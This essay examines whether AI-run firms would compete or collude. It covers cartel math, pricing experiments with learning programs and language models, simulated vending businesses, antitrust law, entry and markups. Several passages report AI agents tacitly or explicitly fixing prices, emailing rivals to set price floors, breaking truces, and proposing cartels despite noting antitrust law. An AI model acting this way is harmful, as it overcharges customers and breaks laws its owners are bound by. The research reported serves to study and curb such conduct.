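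One team's results may help explain the small average. The Conversation (2023) reports that after a number-guessing contest, the losers became more dishonest by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. This resembles Shleifer's argument that owners spend less on ethical conduct when their income falls. But the team had not planned this comparison, and nobody had yet replicated it.

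### Could AI managers learn from trade?

The thesis is about the character of human traders. AI managers mostly get their dispositions from training, so years of trading would not soften them as Hume expected it to soften people. Smith's version applies best to AI managers because it relies on fear of losing business rather than a change in character. An AI-run bakery that cheats its miller loses that supplier, and an owner who wants profits has reason to correct the AI. This works only if the firm keeps a name that others remember, since an owner who can cheaply close a shop and reopen it under another name has little to lose. Fines could work similarly. In an experiment with human participants, Michael Kirchler, Matthias Sutter and colleagues found that the threat of a fine improved moral behaviour both in a market and when people decided alone, whereas getting them more involved with what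 they were trading had no effect.

An AI manager could acquire the habit of considering the other side only if its developers or owners let it learn from its sales. It would then learn what makes customers buy, which may be good bread or a misleading label. Mutual dependence would influence it even less, because it doesn't need anyone's bread, although its firm needs customers who can pay. People who trade also apply whatever they learn about fairness to strangers who will never buy anything from them. If AI systems do most of the trading, fewer people will have that experience.

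## Would AI-run firms compete or fix prices together?

Smith thought that traders who often deal with each other have good reason to be honest. Rivals also meet repeatedly, which gives them a reason to compete less hard. If all five bakeries in a town charge $6 for a loaf that competition would keep at $4, each earns more, and each knows that the others will soon notice if it cuts its price. Economists call this tacit collusion if the owners have no explicit agreement, and a cartel if they do. Cartels are illegal in most countries.

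### When keeping the price high pays

Suppose the five bakeries sell identical bread and together make $10,000 a month in profit at the high price, or $2,000 each. If one owner charged a cent less, every customer in town would switch to her, and she would make nearly the whole $10,000 that month. The other four would then cut their prices to cost and leave them there, and nobody would make a profit again. She would be giving up $2,000 every month to make nearly $10,000 once.

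Her choice depends on how much she values later income. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. If δ is 0.9, next month's $2,000 is worth $1,800 now, the following month's is worth $1,620, and the whole stream is worth $2,000/(1 − 0.9), or $20,000, so she keeps the price high. If δ is 0.7, the stream is worth only about $6,700, and she cheats. At 0.8 the two choices are worth the same.

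For *n* equal sellers who share a total profit of Π in each period, the high price can last if

(Π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, ten sellers 0.9 and a hundred sellers 0.99. A period here means the time a cheat has to enjoy the extra customers before its rivals respond. The shorter that time, the closer δ is to 1 and the more sellers can collude. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the limits are:

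| Time before rivals respond | Discount factor | Most firms that can collude |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.909 | 11 |
| A quarter | 0.976 | 42 |
| A day | 0.99974 | About 3,800 |
| An hour | 0.99999 | About 92,000 |

A firm that undercuts its rivals' high prices gets three months of extra sales if managers review prices every quarter, but only one day if software checks them daily. On this calculation, daily checks could let up to about 3,800 sellers keep prices high. Few markets have close to that many, so almost any group of AI-run firms could do it.

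The calculation shows that a high price can last once everyone charges it, but not how sellers get there. Selling at cost is just as stable, since a bakery that charges $6 alone sells nothing. Sellers who can't talk to each other have to find the same high price by trial and error. The sellers in the model are also identical, but in practice a bakery with cheaper ovens prefers a lower price than its rivals do, and one that can't bake for the whole town gains less by undercutting them. The calculation also leaves out the chance that new bakeries open or a court fines the owners.

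The model also assumes that rivals see every price cut. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that detection is a cartel's main problem, because members cheat in secret, for example by giving a large customer a discount. Rivals have to infer the cheating from the customers they lose. He thought collusion worked best against buyers who reveal what each seller offered them, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

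Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel might survive when its members can't see each other's conduct. If the market price drops, they can't tell whether someone cheated or customers bought less. In Green and Porter's model, the sellers compete hard for a while after any large drop and then return to the high price. The threat of these price wars keeps the sellers from cheating, but the wars still break out when demand falls.

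Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add the chance of detection to the condition for two sellers. Let *D* be a seller's profit in a period when it cheats, *C* its profit when both collude, *N* its profit when both compete, and ρ the chance that the rival notices the cheating. The high price can last if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*))

With many equal sellers, the largest group that can collude on daily prices falls from about 3,800 firms to 39 if a day's cheating has only a 1% chance of being detected. Software therefore helps sellers collude mainly where prices are public. Rivals would find it hard to police an AI-run bakery that quoted each customer a private price, but the bakery could also charge more to customers who seemed desperate.

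### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that fairly simple programs could learn to charge high prices on their own. They simulated two sellers with slightly different products, so a price cut attracted some but not all of the rival's customers. Each seller used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each one. The programs could not communicate, yet they settled above the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too before both returned to the high price, much as human cartels respond when a member cheats.

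Other researchers have disputed how much this shows. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that such programs can end up charging high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Prices ended close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one method prone to high prices. But pairs in which neither program used its rival's prices took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive, which is more than 1,600 years at one price a day.

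Language models need far less practice, because their training data includes a lot about prices and competition. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer first tested them as sellers, using GPT-4 in Calvano's two-seller market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own earlier notes, then set a price. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could not message each other. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

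The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Both versions told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One added that the agent should avoid undermining profitability, while the other added that undercutting a rival could increase sales. Agents given the first version charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their notes expressed more concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had the first time.

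Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-protecting instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, only 29% ended above the competitive price. The wording of the instructions therefore still affected prices, but collusion was much weaker than in the main experiment.

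### Four firms, four models

These experiments gave both sellers the same model, whereas Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market and varied which models ran them. Each seller paid $1 for its product. The competitive price was about $1.33, and the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit was about $2.05. The models were the cheapest versions from four companies and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. Each mix of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without communicating.

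Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all four charged $2.05, a seller that dropped to $1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and cut each rival's to 0.08. The table shows how much the sellers captured of the monopoly rent, the extra profit they would earn by acting as one firm.

| Sellers | Share of monopoly rent | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
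| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| One of each, including GPT | 2% | $1.41 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |

The GPT sellers made no extra profit, but their customers did badly. In most runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly price, until so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. The sellers almost never mentioned cooperation or collusion in their notes. They mostly followed a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices, so the whole market followed whichever seller had last changed its price.

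Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and kept that price, and the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each made less than half of what it would have made by competing. Lee calculates that, on average, customers were worse off in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets than they would have been under a monopoly.

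Mixing models didn't reliably help customers. Lee thinks Gemini's high opening price pulled its rivals' prices up, and that Gemini and Claude mostly stopped reacting to each other after about 30 rounds, so prices stayed where they were. In markets with one seller of each model, Gemini's three rivals usually started lower, and one of them, GPT, never settled on a price. Half of those markets ended close to the competitive price.

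The sellers that raised prices gained less than the sellers that undercut them. When two Gemini firms shared a market with two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek 87% of the monopoly rent per firm and Gemini 59%. Gemini rarely responded to the undercutting once prices had settled. So a price leader may earn less than the firms that follow it, as economists found in older models of human cartels.

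Lee used one set of instructions and the weakest current models, which might behave differently from the stronger ones that an AI-run firm would use for important decisions. The effects of mixing models are also uncertain, because after a correction for seven comparisons, only the market with one of each model differed clearly from the single-model markets, and on only one of two statistical tests.

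### Differences that weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues tested their theory with a DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. Two sellers played up to 1,000 rounds, with instructions that set how patient each one was, and each condition had ten runs. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price of $1.47, while two instructed to consider only the current round competed fully. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when a patient seller faced an impatient one, and 7% above it when both sellers were patient but one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Both results fit the theory, because the threat of a price war does little to deter an impatient seller, and a seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it.

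When a larger model faced a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

Adding sellers eventually lowered prices. Three patient sellers charged $2.00 on average, four charged $1.63 and five charged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which puts four sellers 11% above competition and five sellers 3% above it. Lee's competitive price for four sellers with the same costs and demand is $1.33, so the four sellers charged about 23% above it. More rivals weakened collusion in this experiment, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

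Owners' technical choices also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high even with identical goods if they saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and reset their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An owner might choose the second method simply because it costs less to run, and customers would not know which method a shop used.

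### Cartels among simulated vending machines

The sellers in those experiments could only set prices. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market and Andon Café, tests agents that run a whole simulated business. In its Vending-Bench test, an AI system manages vending machines for a simulated year, buying stock, negotiating with suppliers and handling refunds. The Arena version puts several agents in the same location and lets them email each other, so they can make explicit agreements.

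AI models running simulated businesses have repeatedly agreed to fix prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post by Andon Labs, reports that three earlier Claude models created cartels and that Opus 4.8 did so less often. However, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start colluding on prices in the Arena simulation. In the lab's other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while the comparison model did so in 4.

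The newest reported runs, from the summer of 2026, set Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they used pseudonyms and began coordinating after learning that their machines would share a busy street. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately dropped its price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller on the street and reduced its 65-cent margin by only one cent.

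TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It also ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. At one point it recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

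Customers gain when cartels break down this way, but the agents still formed them, and prices can stay high for some time before a cartel fails. The tests show that capable agents will propose cartels when they have a profit target and an email account. Because Andon Labs designed the tests to expose bad behaviour, they are much weaker evidence of how often agents would do so in a real business with lawyers and an owner worried about the consequences.

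### When the rivals are copies of one model

If most firms buy their AI managers from a few companies, some competing firms will be run by the same model. The usual theory of competition assumes that each seller chooses separately, so a seller considering a price cut can hope its rivals won't cut theirs at the same time. But two copies of a model with the same instructions and information will often make the same choice.

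Suppose two bakeries could make a total profit of $1,000 a day at the high price. If both hold that price, each makes $500. If only one undercuts, it makes nearly $1,000 and the other makes nothing. If both undercut, competition pushes the price down to cost and neither makes a profit. Let *c* be the chance that the two managers make the same choice. Holding the price earns $500 × *c* on average, and undercutting earns about $1,000 × (1 − *c*). Holding is better whenever *c* is above two thirds. If *c* is 90%, holding earns $450 on average and undercutting earns about $100.

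This requires no threat of punishment, so even impatient copies could keep prices high in a single day's trading. But the argument works only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its rival's. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, because cutting one bakery's price doesn't cause the other bakery to cut at the same moment. None of these pricing experiments tested whether models reason this way.

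Lee's results show how alike copies of a model can be. All 220 Claude sellers opened at $2.50 and all 220 Gemini sellers at $3.00, whichever rivals they faced. But GPT sellers' opening prices varied widely, and in half of the all-DeepSeek markets the copies undercut each other by a cent at a time until they were close to the competitive price. Sharing a model therefore does not guarantee collusion, nor is it necessary, since Gemini and Claude sellers colluded with each other.

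*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also tested both same-model and mixed pairs. The sellers chose how much of several products to make, and colluded by dividing the products between them so that each faced less competition. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

Copies also grow apart once they have different experiences. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model, GPT-6-Luna, trade for 30 rounds. Three of the five pairs colluded, and when both agents stayed in place, their prices remained in the collusive range for all of the next ten rounds. When a fresh copy without the earlier notes replaced one agent, prices stayed in that range for only 9 of 30 rounds across the three pairs. Customers did not benefit, because the new agents' opening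 prices were even higher than the cartel price.

Competing shops would usually have different owners, who would give their managers different instructions and sales records. A family that wants regular customers for decades might ask for low prices, while an investor who plans to sell the shop next year might want quick profits. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that such differences would weaken collusion. These differences would matter less if owners all accepted a supplier's standard instructions to maximize long-run profit and bought the same market data. A supplier could also change every shop's behaviour at once with a single update. If one AI system directed all five bakeries, they would in effect be a monopoly.

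### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied its spread. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as reacting faster to a rival. As Lee and Keppo and colleagues summarize the results, profit margins in places with two stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

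This is what tacit collusion would look like, since one station can't keep the price high alone. The German petrol market is also unusually well suited to collusion. Stations have to report price changes within minutes to a public database, where drivers can find cheap petrol but stations can also see their rivals' prices. Because the delay is so short, the cartel condition is easy to satisfy.

The software was much simpler than a language model, and the researchers could not see how it worked. Keppo and colleagues suggest that sellers may need similar software to coordinate, but the finding that both stations had to adopt it does not prove this. Lee also describes studies of online sellers, including one of Amazon, that found price patterns consistent with tacit collusion. AI-run firms have not competed with each other long enough to provide comparable evidence.

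### What the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have long held that rivals do not break this law merely by watching each other and charging the same high price. The offence is the agreement itself, so breaking it by one cent, as Sol did, would be no defence. An owner whose AI manager emailed a rival to propose a price floor would probably be in serious trouble, though it is unclear how courts would treat an agreement that no person knew about.

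The main American case about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it private data on their leases and that it used this data to recommend rents to their competitors. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the program from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues say their results support the government's theory, since sellers colluded less when one of them lacked the other's data.

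Some states have gone further. New York passed a law in 2025 barring landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids firms to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

None of this clearly applies to Lee's Claude sellers. They sent no messages, pooled no private data, and watched prices that every seller in the market could see. A court might decide that their common model was a shared pricing algorithm, but California's main ban still requires a conspiracy. The law could therefore punish the vending agents, whose cartels kept collapsing, but not Lee's sellers, which captured 79% of the monopoly rent.

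Forbidding an AI manager to collude may not be enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave some of their agents a written ban on collusion, which made no reliable difference. When they then tried public rules, with a separate program that checked market results and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Garra similarly found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices only part of the way to the competitive level, while a penalty that grew with the overcharge brought them close to it.

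Regulators would find such penalties much harder to apply to real shops. Garra could calculate the overcharge because the simulation's demand formula gave the competitive price, but nobody has such a formula for bread. If five AI-run bakeries all raised their loaf from $4 to $5 in the same week, a regulator would have to work out how much of the extra dollar came from higher flour prices.

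## Can new firms discipline a dominant AI-run firm?

Sellers need each other's cooperation to collude. But if one AI-run bakery bought the other four in town, it could raise the price of a loaf from $4 to $6 on its own, and customers would have no other bakery in town to switch to. Its owner might still keep the price low for fear that a high one would attract a new competitor.

### A baker with a van

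The economist William Baumol argued in *Contestable Markets* (1982) that the fear of new competitors can be enough to discipline a dominant firm. In the theory, which he developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig, a market is contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry is free if a newcomer can produce as cheaply as the existing firm, the incumbent, and buyers think its product is just as good. Opening may still take a lot of money, as long as the newcomer can recover it on leaving, apart from ordinary wear and tear.

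Suppose the town buys 10,000 loaves a month and each costs $4 to make, including an ordinary return on the owner's money. The lone bakery charges $6. A baker from the next town drives in with ovens in her van, sells loaves at $5.80, takes all the trade and makes $18,000 in a month. When the old bakery cuts its price, she leaves. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry, and the bakery can prevent it only by charging about $4 all along. The bakery also has to avoid waste. If paying an idle employee raised its costs to $4.50 a loaf, the visiting baker could undercut that too.

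Baumol concluded that when a market has one seller and no history of entry, this may be a sign that the seller is behaving well. He also thought governments should be wary of making exit expensive. He objected to a proposal in Congress that would have required many factories to give two years' notice before closing and a year's severance pay. In his theory, rules that protect workers when a firm closes also shelter incumbents, because they give newcomers more to lose if they fail.

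He wrote that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". He also found a case in which entry is wasteful. Suppose ovens for 100 loaves a day cost $100,000 and ovens for 200 cost $160,000. The town wants 100 loaves a day now and will want 200 in 45 years. Since idle ovens tie up money, the cheapest plan is to build for 100 now and add another 100 later, at $1,000 per daily loaf. But a newcomer who arrives in 45 years can build for all 200 at $800 per daily loaf and undercut the old bakery. The old bakery can't cover the difference by charging more in the early years, because that would attract a newcomer then. The town therefore pays for 300 loaves of daily capacity when it needs only 200.

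### What a newcomer has to expect

The baker with the van can ignore how the old bakery will respond, because she can leave at no cost. Most newcomers have sunk costs, meaning money they can't get back if they leave. It pays to enter only if

profit before the incumbent responds + profit after it responds > sunk cost

Suppose she needs a proper shop, which costs $60,000 to open, and could resell the ovens for $20,000, so her sunk cost is $40,000. She matches the $6 price and wins half the town's trade, which earns her $10,000 a month until the old bakery cuts its price to $4. After that, neither makes a profit. If the cut comes after six months, she has earned $60,000 and comes out $20,000 ahead, but if it comes after two, she loses $20,000.

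The old bakery can work out the highest price it can charge without making entry worthwhile. That price is $4 plus the sunk cost divided by the number of loaves a newcomer could sell before the price cut.

| Time before the old bakery cuts its price | Highest safe price if a newcomer sinks $40,000 | Highest safe price if a newcomer sinks $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A year | $4.67 | $4.07 |
| Four months | $6.00 | $4.20 |
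| A month | $12.00 | $4.80 |
| A day | $244 | $28 |

If a bakery's software reacts to new rivals within a day, even a newcomer that risks only $4,000 would have to charge $28 a loaf to recover its money in time, and nobody would pay that. The threat of new rivals therefore doesn't stop the bakery from charging as much as its customers will pay. Fast pricing software, which helps rivals collude, also helps a lone seller keep rivals out.

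The calculation assumes that the old bakery would cut its price to cost, which would hurt it too. A human owner might prefer to share the town's customers at $5. But an owner could publicly instruct an AI manager to undercut any newcomer, and a program is perhaps more likely than a person to carry out a threat that loses money. A firm that never paid out its profits could also afford a longer price war. Newcomers can protect themselves by signing contracts with customers in advance, though ordinary shoppers rarely sign them. If a chain of cafés agrees to buy a newcomer's bread at $5 for a year, a price cut by the old bakery won't reduce that income.

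### Testing the theory on airlines

Airlines looked like the best real example of a market where the threat of entry could hold down prices, because an airline losing money on one route can move its aircraft to another within a week. After the United States deregulated the industry in 1978, early fares on some longer routes seemed to fit this theory. But later studies generally found higher fares on routes that fewer airlines flew, which should not happen if the threat of entry is enough.

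Michael Whinston and Scott Collins tested the theory with share prices in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets* (1990). In a contestable market, an airline earns no extra profit on a route, so it has little to lose when a rival announces flights there. But when the low-cost airline People Express announced new routes, shares in the airlines already serving them fell.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2004), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, separated the effect of the threat of entry from the effect of entry itself. They studied Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier that added 21 airports between 1993 and 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*. Once Southwest served the airports at both ends of a route, it became much more likely to start flying the route itself, and incumbents cut their fares significantly at that point. According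 to Goolsbee and Syverson, more than half of Southwest's total effect on incumbents' fares came before it began flying the route. Fares to and from competing airports that Southwest did not serve did not fall, so a general drop in fares can't explain the cuts.

These results support a weaker version of Baumol's theory. Potential competitors do restrain prices, but in a perfectly contestable market fares would already have been as low as they could go, so airlines could not have cut them further when Southwest came closer to entering. Fares also fell only when a particular, credible rival threatened to enter, although hundreds of aircraft could in principle have flown any of these routes.

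Some incumbents have fought new firms only after they entered the market. Snider, in *Predatory Incentives and Predation Policy*, describes how American Airlines cut fares and added many more seats when small low-cost airlines entered four markets from its Dallas hub. In 1999 the Justice Department sued, alleging that American was giving up profits to drive the newcomers out and raise fares afterwards. American won, partly because the government could not prove that it had priced below cost. An AI-run firm that could reprice every route within minutes would be more daunting to new firms, and the same legal test would apply to it.

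### The dispute over rising markups

If newcomers can enter easily, unusually high profits should not last. Economists disagree about whether they have been lasting longer. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated markups, meaning how far prices exceed the cost of making one more unit. Among publicly traded American companies, the average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the typical firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because markups increased among firms where they were already high, and because customers moved to those firms.

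Company accounts do not record the cost of one more unit, so they inferred it:

price ÷ cost of one more unit = θ × sales ÷ spending on variable inputs

Variable inputs are things like flour and bakers' hours, and θ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more of them. If a bakery sells $10,000 of bread a month, spends $5,000 on variable inputs and has a θ of 0.8, the ratio of its price to its marginal cost is 0.8 × $10,000 / $5,000 = 1.6, a markup of 60%.

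Critics object that the result depends on which costs count as variable. Suppose the bakery replaces $1,000 of bakers' hours with software that costs $1,000 a month, however many loaves it sells. The accounts now list that money as overhead. The same formula gives 0.8 × 10,000 ÷ 4,000, or 2.0, so the markup seems to have risen to 100%, although price and profit haven't changed. The estimate would be right only if θ also fell. James Traina found that markups had risen much less when he also counted marketing and management as variable costs. Steve Bond and colleagues argued that θ can't be measured properly from sales figures that mix prices with quantities.

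De Loecker and colleagues replied partly by pointing to profits, which are calculated after subtracting overhead. By their estimate, the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%. Other economists accept that large firms have gained market share but think many of them won customers by being more productive, which is what market selection should produce.

AI-run firms are likely to make it harder to tell whether new firms can discipline a dominant firm, because they replace wages with software. A high measured markup at an AI-run firm would be weak evidence that nobody can compete with it. Better evidence would be whether its profits stayed high for years and whether any new firm had tried to enter its market.

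### Buying the newcomer

An incumbent can also remove a threat by buying it. Suppose a company's drug earns $100 million, and a start-up is working on a rival drug that would cost another $30 million to finish. If the start-up sold the new drug itself, it would earn $40 million, and the company's earnings from the old drug would fall to $50 million. The start-up should finish the drug because it would gain $10 million by doing so.

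But if the company owned both drugs and coordinated their prices, they might earn $110 million together. Finishing the new drug would then add only $10 million in earnings but require $30 million of spending, so the company would shelve it. It could pay the start-up $20 million, twice what the project is worth to its founders, and still save $30 million. The company and the founders would both gain, but patients would lose a second drug.

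Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for acquisitions meant to stop a future rival, using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. After an acquisition, a project was about a quarter less likely to continue if it overlapped with the buyer's existing products. The gap was largest when the buyer faced little competition or its patents were far from expiring. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were meant to stop a future rival. These deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the US competition authorities.

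Fewer than one in ten acquisitions were of this kind. Some people found start-ups because they hope to sell them to a large company, so banning such sales might lead to fewer new firms. But the study measures only projects that stopped, and a buyer can also weaken competition by finishing a product and charging more for it.

### Copied managers and the size of firms

Economists have long thought that firms stop growing partly because large ones are hard to manage. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a large firm needs several layers of managers, and some of what the top intended is lost at each one. Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967. If each layer carries out 90% of what the one above wanted, six layers carry out 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what the top intended. If the managers were copies of one AI system and lost only 1% at each layer, six layers would carry out 94%.

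Dwarkesh Patel develops this idea in the 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, and a central system would absorb what they learned. Patel thinks the agency problem between a firm's managers and its staff would disappear, because nobody inside would have separate aims. He also cites the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms grow when coordinating work internally costs less than buying it from outside. On that view, AI firms would become much larger than today's. Patel says he is only 25% sure of this picture.

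He doesn't expect one firm to take over the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide. If a bakery also owned its mill and its wheat farm, its AI manager would have no market price for judging whether its own flour was worth making. Hayek made a similar objection to central planning. Copying AI managers also spreads mistakes. If one human manager in a chain of 1,000 shops misjudges a new loaf, one shop suffers, but 1,000 copies of an AI manager would probably all misjudge it. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive missed errors for much the same reason.

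The ease of copying AI managers could also help newcomers. If an incumbent can copy its best manager at almost no cost, a newcomer may be able to rent an equally good one by the hour. Finding and training managers is a large sunk cost for many new businesses, but a newcomer that rents an AI system can stop paying when it leaves the market. Newcomers might also enter many more trades, since the same rented system could run a bakery this year and a laundry the next.

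Patel's essay also gives the main reason to doubt this. He predicts that once any firm can copy labour, a firm's advantage will come from knowledge that others can't legally copy. General Motors could hire or replicate Tesla's engineers, he writes, but would still lack the driving software and the millions of hours of driving behind it. A bakery has little such knowledge beyond its recipes and sales records. A delivery company with ten years of data on every street has much more, and its AI managers would keep adding to it. So AI control could well make it easier for new firms to enter the bakery business and harder for them to enter delivery.

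### Who can enter the AI industry?

The companies that make AI models show how entry works when a product is easy to copy, though they are not AI-run firms themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these leads were too small to be statistically reliable, but no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days.

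This counts models, not companies. A later table from Epoch AI, which names each model's developer, also lists 17 record-setters in that period. OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google two. Eight replaced a model from the same company, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. The contest continued after June, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

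This is real rivalry, and customers benefit from it, but all the leaders were already in the business when GPT-4 came out. Outsiders have done less well:

- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, came closest. Its Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, when the record was 147.5. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that it used more than seven times as much computing power in training as GPT-5, which overtook it a month later.
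- Thinking Machines, a start-up that former OpenAI staff launched in 2025, released its Inkling models in July 2026. The better of the two scored about the same as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier.
- Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in the same month, with a score that OpenAI had passed in March.

Catching up seems to take much less computing power than leading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score eight months later, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that training it took about a seventh of the computing power. Many of these followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the years before. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap is six months. It may be wider still, because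 open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and the leading companies don't always release their best models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months.

The money needed to lead is growing quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, Tom's Hardware reported that year. That was 77% more than the year before. According to Epoch, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a newcomer that bought as much capacity as a leader bought nine months earlier would get only half of what the leader buys now.

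In Baumol's theory, large costs don't block entry if a firm can recover them when it leaves the market. A company that gives up on AI can rent out its data centre, though its chips lose value as better ones appear. But it can't recover the cost of training a model that nobody wants. If a company spent $1 billion training a model that led for seven weeks, and customers paid extra only for the leading model, it would have to earn more than $140 million a week to get the money back. In practice, customers also pay for second-best models, which is one reason several companies can survive.

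Larger companies have also absorbed some of the outsiders. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot, and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The deal gave Microsoft much of what it would have gained by buying the company. British regulators reviewed and cleared the deal. In September 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. That promise matters to newcomers because many developers get open-weight models from Hugging Face. Neither deal is clearly a killer acquisition, since both companies had reasons to use what they acquired.

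Newcomers that rent models also risk being cut off by their supplier. Cursor's popular tool for writing software relied partly on OpenAI's models. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, then bought Cursor. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. Cursor was no longer independent by then, and OpenAI had an understandable reason not to supply a competitor. But a firm managed by a rented model could lose its manager in the same way if the supplier opened a rival business or was bought by one.

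Opening a bakery could therefore be easy even if very few new firms can supply the AI managers that bakeries use. Open-weight models limit how much a supplier could exploit this. Running a bakery probably doesn't require the newest model, so a baker who is overcharged or cut off could switch to an open-weight model that is four to six months behind. That protection lasts only as long as some companies find it worthwhile to give their models away.

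## Can prices restrain AI agents that pursue their own aims?

If prices are informative, a baker choosing among AI managers from several suppliers can tell a good one from one that wastes flour without understanding the software. The wasteful manager will rent for less, its supplier will earn less from it, and fewer bakeries will use it. But buyers can only pay less for faults they can detect, and the faults of an AI system with its own aims may be hard to detect.

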